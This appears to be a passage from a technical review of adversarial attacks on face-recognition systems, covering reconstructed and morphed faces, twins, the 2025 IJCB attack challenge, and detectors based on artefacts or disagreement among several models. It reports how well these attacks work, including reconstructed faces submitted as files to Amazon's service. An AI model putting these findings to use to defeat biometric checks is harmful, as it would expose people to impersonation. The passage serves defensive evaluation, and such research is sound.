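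Amazon's service accepted 92.8% of the faces reconstructed from LFW at its law-enforcement threshold of 99% confidence, compared with 0.33% for an earlier method. The paper also tested a different image generator, which produces pictures of 512 by 512 pixels instead of 128 by 128, and reports a success rate of 53.92% on the same photographs at the same threshold. In both cases, the researchers sent image files directly to the service without using a camera.

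Reconstructed faces also fooled three open models at an estimated false accept rate of one in a million, with success rates from 32.6% on a vision transformer to 89.3% on a ResNet-100. The 32.6% may understate the risk, because the transformer's threshold looks suspiciously high. The threshold rises by about 0.05 for each tenfold cut in the false accept rate down to one in 100,000, then jumps from 0.30 to 0.52 at one in a million. Only about eight pairs in each sample determine the 0.52 value, so a few photographs of one person filed under two names could explain the jump. At the 0.30 threshold, the transformer accepted 99.6% of the reconstructed faces.

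The reconstructed faces sometimes matched better than real photographs. At the 0.52 threshold, the transformer accepted 32.0% of the genuine pairs in AgeDB, which show people at different ages, but 50.3% of the faces reconstructed from that set.

The reconstructed-face attack works because models arrange faces in similar ways. If two models place the same people at nearly the same angles from one another, an attacker can use one model's scores to estimate where a person lies in the other model's embedding space. For perturbations, by contrast, similar embeddings were only loosely linked to shared weaknesses.

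Kim and colleagues aimed each image at one system and did not test it on the others, so nobody knows how often several models would disagree. There are two reasons to expect agreement. The attacker generates the image using a public ArcFace model, so the image should match the target on that model as well as on the attacked one. The researchers also trained their generator so that several models would recognise the identity in its images. Submitting the faces made for Amazon's system to the three open models would show how often the models disagree on them.

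The researchers say that the reconstructed faces barely resemble their targets, so even if every model accepted one, a person comparing the two pictures might see the mistake at once. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared the judgements of 177 people and 10 face-recognition networks. It found that the people and networks broadly agreed about pairs showing the same person but disagreed sharply about which different people look alike. For this kind of attack, a human reviewer may give a more useful second opinion than another network.

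The simplest mitigation is to hide the confidence scores, although Kim and colleagues note that insiders could still see them. They also tested two changes to the target model while keeping the attacker's model the same. Training with a loss that spreads the embeddings more evenly reduced attack success at the one-in-a-million threshold to 41.3%, compared with 89.3% and 84.9% for two other models with the same backbone. A model designed to stay accurate at much stricter thresholds, which arranges faces differently from public models, reduced it to 0.13%. Adding this second model to a disagreement detector looks promising, at least until attackers find a model of their own that resembles it.

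### Twins and look-alikes

Models can also mistake one identical twin for the other in real, unaltered photos. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that set each algorithm's threshold to accept one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people. At those thresholds, most of the algorithms accepted one twin as the other 98% to 99% of the time.

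If three algorithms each accept 98% of twin pairs, all three must accept at least 94% of them, so a disagreement detector would flag at most 6%. The best algorithm in the evaluation accepted 47.5%. With it added, the detector would flag at least half of the twin pairs, but an operator could get the same protection by using that algorithm alone. An algorithm can also accept few twin pairs because it rejects many genuine pairs, so the operator would need to check its true accept rate first.

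Zang and colleagues found that current face-recognition models ignore skin marks that often distinguish twins. They collected photographs of 80 pairs of celebrity twins, 43 of which have a mole, freckle or other mark that tells the twins apart. The models judged just over 76% of the photograph pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In an earlier experiment they describe, 25 people averaged 93% on controlled photographs of twins, and mentioned skin marks far more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A separate check of skin marks on a high-resolution photograph might therefore help more than another embedding model.

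Unrelated look-alikes cause a milder version of the same problem. Joshi, Rigau and colleagues ran three face-recognition algorithms on 32 pairs of look-alikes in *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities* (2022). According to Peter Attia's *genetic similarities between unrelated look alikes*, all three algorithms grouped the same 16 pairs together. This shows that separate algorithms can agree about a resemblance between strangers, but it does not give a miss rate, because grouping is not the same as passing a match threshold.

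Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations*, trained a classifier to detect look-alikes directly from the differences between the embeddings of two photographs. Its equal error rate was about 2.7%, meaning that it missed about 2.7% of look-alikes when set to flag the same share of genuine pairs. So the embeddings contain useful information that a single similarity score discards. At that setting, however, a million genuine comparisons would produce about 27,000 false alarms.

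### Morphed photographs

A morphed photograph blends the faces of two or more people. If one of them enrols with it, for instance by submitting it for a passport, the others may also be able to pass as that person.

The geometry of embeddings makes it hard to prevent one face from matching several people. Two strangers' embeddings are usually almost at right angles, so a point halfway between them is about 45 degrees from each, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. If the embeddings of N people are all at right angles to one another, the point in the middle has a cosine similarity of 1/√N with each, or 0.5 for four people.

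A new photograph of either person will also differ from the one used in the morph, which lowers the score. Given the average scores in Mahmoudifar's system (0.607 for the same person and −0.009 for different people), a point halfway between two people would still score about 0.42 against a new photograph of either, well above the threshold of 0.227.

The same geometry casts doubt on one of Nazari's conclusions. For nearly every random group of two to four people, Nazari found a single embedding that matched all of them, even with the safest settings tested, and argued that this would be impossible if the models separated people well. But the ArcFace threshold in that test equals a score of 0.36. A point in the middle of seven people's embeddings, all at right angles to one another, would score 0.38 with each and pass. Such points exist even when a model separates people very well, and rejecting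 them would require a much stricter threshold.

Nazari also altered a photograph of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton so that ArcFace matched it to all four Beatles, although it still looked like Hinton. With other people and targets, the success rate ranged from 25% to 100%. The Hinton image has the effect of a morph, but it is a perturbation fitted to ArcFace, so a second model might well not match it to any of the Beatles. A true morph contains visible features of everyone in it, so accurate models should all place it somewhere between those people, and they would agree because their results were correct.

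### When agreement is correct

A stolen photograph of the target is the clearest example of correct agreement. Every model should report a match, because the photograph does show that person. The deception is in how the photograph reached the system, which comparing more embeddings cannot reveal.

A liveness check looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a print, a screen or a mask. Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020) recommend this check against master faces in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, but warn that it may not work well on kinds of images it was not developed for. An image-origin check tries to confirm that the picture came from the system's own camera and was not replaced or edited. This matters for online identity checks, where an attacker may be able to submit a file directly, as the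 researchers did in the tests on Amazon's service.

Neither check stops a twin, who is a living person in front of a real camera. To tell twins apart, the system needs evidence that only one of them has, such as a password or a device.

With a morph, the person at the gate is also real and the stored picture is the false one, so the check has to happen at enrolment. An office that takes the photograph itself, instead of accepting one from the applicant, removes the easiest way to submit a morph.

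## The 2025 attack challenge and detectors that use one model or none

A detector can recognise an altered photograph without comparing face models, either by looking for traces that an attack leaves in the pixels or by examining how a single face model behaves. Such detectors need no second set of stored embeddings, so running several models is worth the extra computation and storage only if it catches attacks that these detectors miss or raises fewer false alarms. The best recent benchmark is a 2025 competition.

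### How the challenge worked

The Portuguese company Youverse and the University of Coimbra organised the challenge for the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tracks. In the detection track, teams had to classify single images as clean or adversarial. In the resilience track, they had to build recognition systems that still gave the right answer on altered images.

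The organisers built the gradient attacks on one surrogate, a public ArcFace model that took no part in the evaluation. Teams received CelebA and LFW photographs altered by ten methods, including DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and a momentum attack. The private test used good-quality photographs, similar to those in visa applications, and four methods:

- SI-FGSM computes the gradient on several scaled versions of the image to improve transfer.
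- PI-FGSM concentrates the perturbation in small patches.
- Grid occlusion covers the face with a grid of black lines.
- The most-significant-bit attack changes the bits that matter most to each pixel's value, which leaves visible, structured marks.

The organisers used all four for evasion but only the first two for impersonation. PI-FGSM was also one of the ten training methods, and SI-FGSM belongs to the same family as several others, although the organisers describe the test attacks as unseen. Only grid occlusion and bit manipulation therefore test whether a detector recognises a new kind of attack. None of the attacks targeted the detectors, so the results don't cover adaptive attackers.

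### Detection without a face model

| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 |

The winner, BioLab-0, is a small convolutional network that detects fine pixel patterns and does not compute an embedding. Its designers trained it to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately. To classify an image, it adds up the scores for the ten attacks. Tremoço and colleagues think that this design, along with mild variation of the training images, helped it recognise new attacks. BioLab-1 is the same network with different training and a different cut-off.

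BioLab-0 raises too many false alarms for most uses. In the earlier example of a million comparisons, including ten attacks, it would catch nearly all the attacks but raise about 34,700 false alarms. Team-Roma's detector would raise about 4,300 and miss one attack on average.

An operator could set a stricter cut-off for BioLab-0. At any cut-off, the miss rate multiplied by the false alarm rate cannot exceed 1 minus the AUC, so with an AUC of 0.9995, the detector would miss at most about 5% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. The three-model detector in the example missed 16% at that rate, assuming transfer rates of 0.4 and independent errors. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from a test and the other from assumptions, but it gives a benchmark for detectors based on disagreement. At a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, the rate needed for half of the alarms to be real,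 the AUC puts no useful limit on the miss rate.

Grid occlusion was the hardest attack to detect. Team-Roma's entry, which the organisers placed third, had an AUC of 0.773 on it, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai entries scored above 0.93. Team-Roma used a ResNet-18 that received each image along with compressed, greyscale and otherwise processed copies of it.

The overall scores largely hide this weakness. An overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each attack, weighted by the number of images, so Team-Roma's overall AUC of 0.9888 is possible only if grid images made up less than 5% of the attack images. Grid occlusion, which Tremoço and colleagues suggest as the reason for the entry's high miss rate, therefore cannot fully explain it. Even if the detector missed every grid image, other attacks must account for at least 3.8 percentage points of the 8.73% miss rate.

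### Several recognition systems on the same images

The resilience track ran several recognition systems on the same altered images but did not test a disagreement detector. Team-Roma blurred each image before giving it to a FaceNet model. The Gradient Ascent team cleaned each image with a restoration network and then used a model with an IR-SE50 backbone. SaeidUCC trained its network on images altered with PGD.

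The table shows how often each attack succeeded. Gradient Ascent submitted two entries with success rates within three percentage points of each other, so the table includes only the first. The row for clean pairs gives each system's equal error rate. The last two columns give bounds like those in the three-model example.

| Images | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC | First two both wrong | First two conflict |
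|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% | 0–4.1% | 8.8–17.0% |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% | 0–6.1% | 4.8–17.0% |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% | 0–13.9% | 6.0–33.7% |
| SI-FGSM, evasion | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% | 0–14.0% | 6.8–34.8% |
| PI-FGSM, evasion | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% | 0–27.6% | 13.1–68.2% |
| Grid occlusion, evasion | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% | 44.2–71.1% | 2.1–55.8% |
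| Most significant bit, evasion | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% | 81.7–81.8% | 18.2–18.3% |

Disagreement among systems could reveal many SI-FGSM impersonation attacks. Their success rate ranged from 6.1% to 47% across the systems, so at most 6.1% of the images fooled every system. If an operator's main model were the ArcFace surrogate and every image fooled it, adding Team-Roma's system would expose 94% of these attacks.

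But conflicts among the submitted systems would be weak evidence that an image had been altered. SaeidUCC's system was wrong on 39% of clean pairs, so it would conflict with Team-Roma's on at least 35% of genuine pairs without any attack. Gradient Ascent's system accepted 10.9% of the SI-FGSM impersonations, which is below its clean error rate of 12.9%, so the attack may have had no effect on it. This comparison is approximate because Tremoço and colleagues do not state the thresholds used for the success rates.

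Bit manipulation causes little disagreement among the systems. It fooled each system at least 82% of the time, and at least 76.6% of the images must have fooled all four entries. Team-Roma's and Gradient Ascent's systems would disagree on about 18% of these images, hardly more than the 9% to 17% expected on clean pairs. The attack probably damages information that every face model needs. If so, a model with a different design would fail too.

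An image like this is mainly useful for evading a watch list. But a human reviewer would notice the marks, and the best entries in the detection track caught almost all of these images. An artefact detector therefore works well on the attack that model disagreement is worst at detecting.

For grid occlusion, the averages don't settle the question, because the first two systems might disagree on 2% of the images or on 56%, depending on whether they failed on the same ones.

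### Detectors trained without examples of the attack

BioLab-0 was trained on ten attacks, and a detector trained on fewer can entirely miss attacks it hasn't seen. The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues that tested SID on faces also trained a standard image network on one attack at a time. The table gives the share of adversarial faces that network caught. TIM smooths the perturbation so that it transfers better to other models, and Adv-Makeup uses an image generator to alter part of the face.

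| Attack in training | FGSM | PGD | TIM | Adv-Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 100% | 6.8% | 0% |
| TIM | 71.3% | 85.8% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Adv-Makeup | 22.1% | 19.9% | 23.2% | 98.5% |

Detection also depended on the size of the perturbation. A detector trained on FGSM images with a perturbation limit of 10 brightness steps caught all the images at that limit, 66.2% at a limit of 5 and 0.8% at a limit of 3.

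Wang and colleagues trained their detector without attack examples, using real faces and copies with artificial noise. They added random changes to single pixels and to blocks of pixels, and soft-edged patches of colour around the eyes, nose and mouth. Their detector divides the face into 49 regions and judges the image by the most suspicious one.

On LFW, the AUC was at least 0.997 for all eight gradient attacks. On CelebA-HQ, it ranged from 0.917 to 0.997 for those attacks, and was 0.966 and 0.897 for two attacks made with image generators. The method needs neither examples of attacks nor access to the face model. But a detector trained on LFW failed on CelebA-HQ, so an operator would have to train it on photographs like the ones its own cameras take.

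FaceGuard, which Deb and colleagues introduced in 2020, creates its own attacks during training. A generator produces new perturbations that fool a FaceNet model, while the detector learns to recognise them. The detector averaged 99.81% accuracy on LFW against six attacks not used in training, all aimed at ArcFace. It flagged 28 of 9,164 real photographs (0.31%) and missed 46 of 54,984 adversarial ones.

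Training the detector and the generator together was essential. When Deb and colleagues instead trained the detector on images from a generator that had already been trained, its accuracy on AdvFaces images fell from 99.84% to 52.01%, barely better than guessing.

FaceGuard is also designed to remove the perturbation from a flagged image instead of rejecting the image. This raised ArcFace's true accept rate under attack from 34.27% to 77.46% and hardly changed the rate for real photographs. Kilany and Mahfouz note that cleaning only the flagged images avoids the false rejections that cleaning every image can cause. A disagreement detector could use the same response, but researchers would first have to test whether cleaning makes the models agree on the right person.

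FaceGuard's results are now mainly of historical interest, because the six attacks it was tested on all date from 2019 or earlier and none was designed to evade the detector.

### Looking inside one model

In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) tracked an image's features through the hidden layers of one face model. After each of the model's 16 blocks, they measured how far these features were from those typical of each of 500 people. A small network then used these 8,000 distances, which trace how the model arrives at an identity, to classify the image as real or adversarial.

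Massoli and colleagues trained this detector on attacks against a classifier and then tested it on attacks against embeddings. The AUC reached 0.98 for impersonation, where the attack imitates a chosen person, but only 0.70 for evasion, where any wrong identity will do. They suggest that an evasion attack stops at the nearest wrong identity, so the image's path through the layers looks more normal. Disagreement among models also usually detects impersonation better than evasion, so the two methods may miss many of the same attacks.

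Deb and colleagues retested two versions of the detector, which averaged 69% and 70% accuracy even after training on all six attacks. All six were evasion attacks, which Massoli and colleagues had found harder for the method to detect. The method also needs access to the model's hidden layers, so an operator who uses a commercial service can't use it.

### Running one model on changed copies

An operator can also run one model on slightly changed copies of an image and check whether the model's output stays the same. The two-crop check and feature squeezing both work this way. In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models*, Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019) chose this approach partly because they doubted that several models would disagree about an attack that transfers well.

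The detector was tested on a classifier of ships, aircraft and similar objects. Rotating a clean image by half a degree changed the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the same rotation of an FGSM image changed it by an average of 33 points. The detector tried 60 rotations of increasing size and flagged the image if any of them changed the confidence by more than a cut-off. Other versions stretched, shrank or shifted the image.

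| Change to the image | Attacks caught | Clean images passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 79.3% | 97% |
| Shear | 90.0% | 100% |
| Scaling | 85.3% | 100% |
| Shift | 93.7% | 100% |

The perfect scores on clean images look optimistic. For a one-degree shear, the stated rule gives a cut-off of about 5.6 percentage points, but the confidence for one clean image in the tuning set moved by 27 points. The study is also old, covers only one single-step attack and does not involve faces.

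More recent results on face recognition suggest the method would work on some perturbations but not others. Mahmoudifar found that JPEG compression, blurring and median filtering partly restored a face model's accuracy under FGSM and PGD. A check that compares scores before and after compression should therefore detect some of these attacks. But Mahmoudifar warns that tests without an adaptive attacker can overstate how well such defences work.

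*AEGIS* (2025), which alters 3D face avatars to prevent recognition, shows that a perturbation can survive these changes. The researchers applied JPEG compression, blur, downscaling and changes of brightness and colour to avatars of 60 people. After any one of these changes, a face model not used to build the perturbations matched at most 1.67% of the avatars, or one person in 60. If the model finds no match before or after a change, a consistency check that compares its decisions won't flag the avatar. The similarity score might still change, so a check that compares scores could do better.

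### What disagreement could add

*StyleAT* distinguishes between deciding whether an image has been edited and deciding whose face it shows. An artefact detector looks for editing, but an edit makes models disagree only if it changes at least one model's answer, or moves its score or embedding far enough.

An artefact detector can therefore raise an alarm about a harmless edit. In the self-perturbation study, the detector was tested on perturbations of 5 brightness steps. Wang and colleagues put the attack's success rate at that size below 1%, so most of the images the detector caught presumably would not have made face models disagree. A detector based on disagreement has the advantage of ignoring harmless edits, especially if honest users submit photographs retouched by an app.

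Disagreement among models adds to an artefact detector only if it catches harmful images that the detector misses. Warped faces account for 44 of FaceGuard's 46 misses, but many of these may not have fooled ArcFace, which still accepted 68% of genuine pairs when one photograph was warped in this way. Generated faces, such as master faces and reconstructed faces, may be a better test because they need not contain the pixel noise that artefact detectors look for.

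A second detector could add very little on familiar attacks. BioLab-0 missed 0.19% of the attacks in the challenge, which leaves at most 19 in every 10,000 for a second detector to catch. If the second detector's models disagreed on 1% of clean comparisons, it could add up to 10,000 false alarms per million of them. A second detector looks much more useful against a new kind of attack that the artefact detector misses half the time.

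Researchers could use existing material to test an artefact detector and model disagreement together. According to Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks*, Youverse released the benchmark, the dataset and the attack software after the competition. Researchers would run the detector and several accurate face models on every image and save each result. They would then count how many of the successful attacks missed by the detector made the face models disagree, and compare this with the same count for clean images that passed the detector.

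Suppose the models disagreed on 20% of the attacks that the artefact detector passed and 1% of the clean images it passed. Disagreement would then multiply the odds that a passed image was an attack by 20. If the models disagreed on 1% of both, using the extra models would add no information.

The test should also compare the combination with the artefact detector alone at the same total false alarm rate, because loosening the detector's cut-off might catch the same attacks without using disagreement. It should leave some kinds of attack out of the detector's training, since disagreement can help most with attacks the detector hasn't seen. It would also need face models much more accurate than those in the resilience track, and some poor-quality clean photographs, which the visa-style test set lacks.
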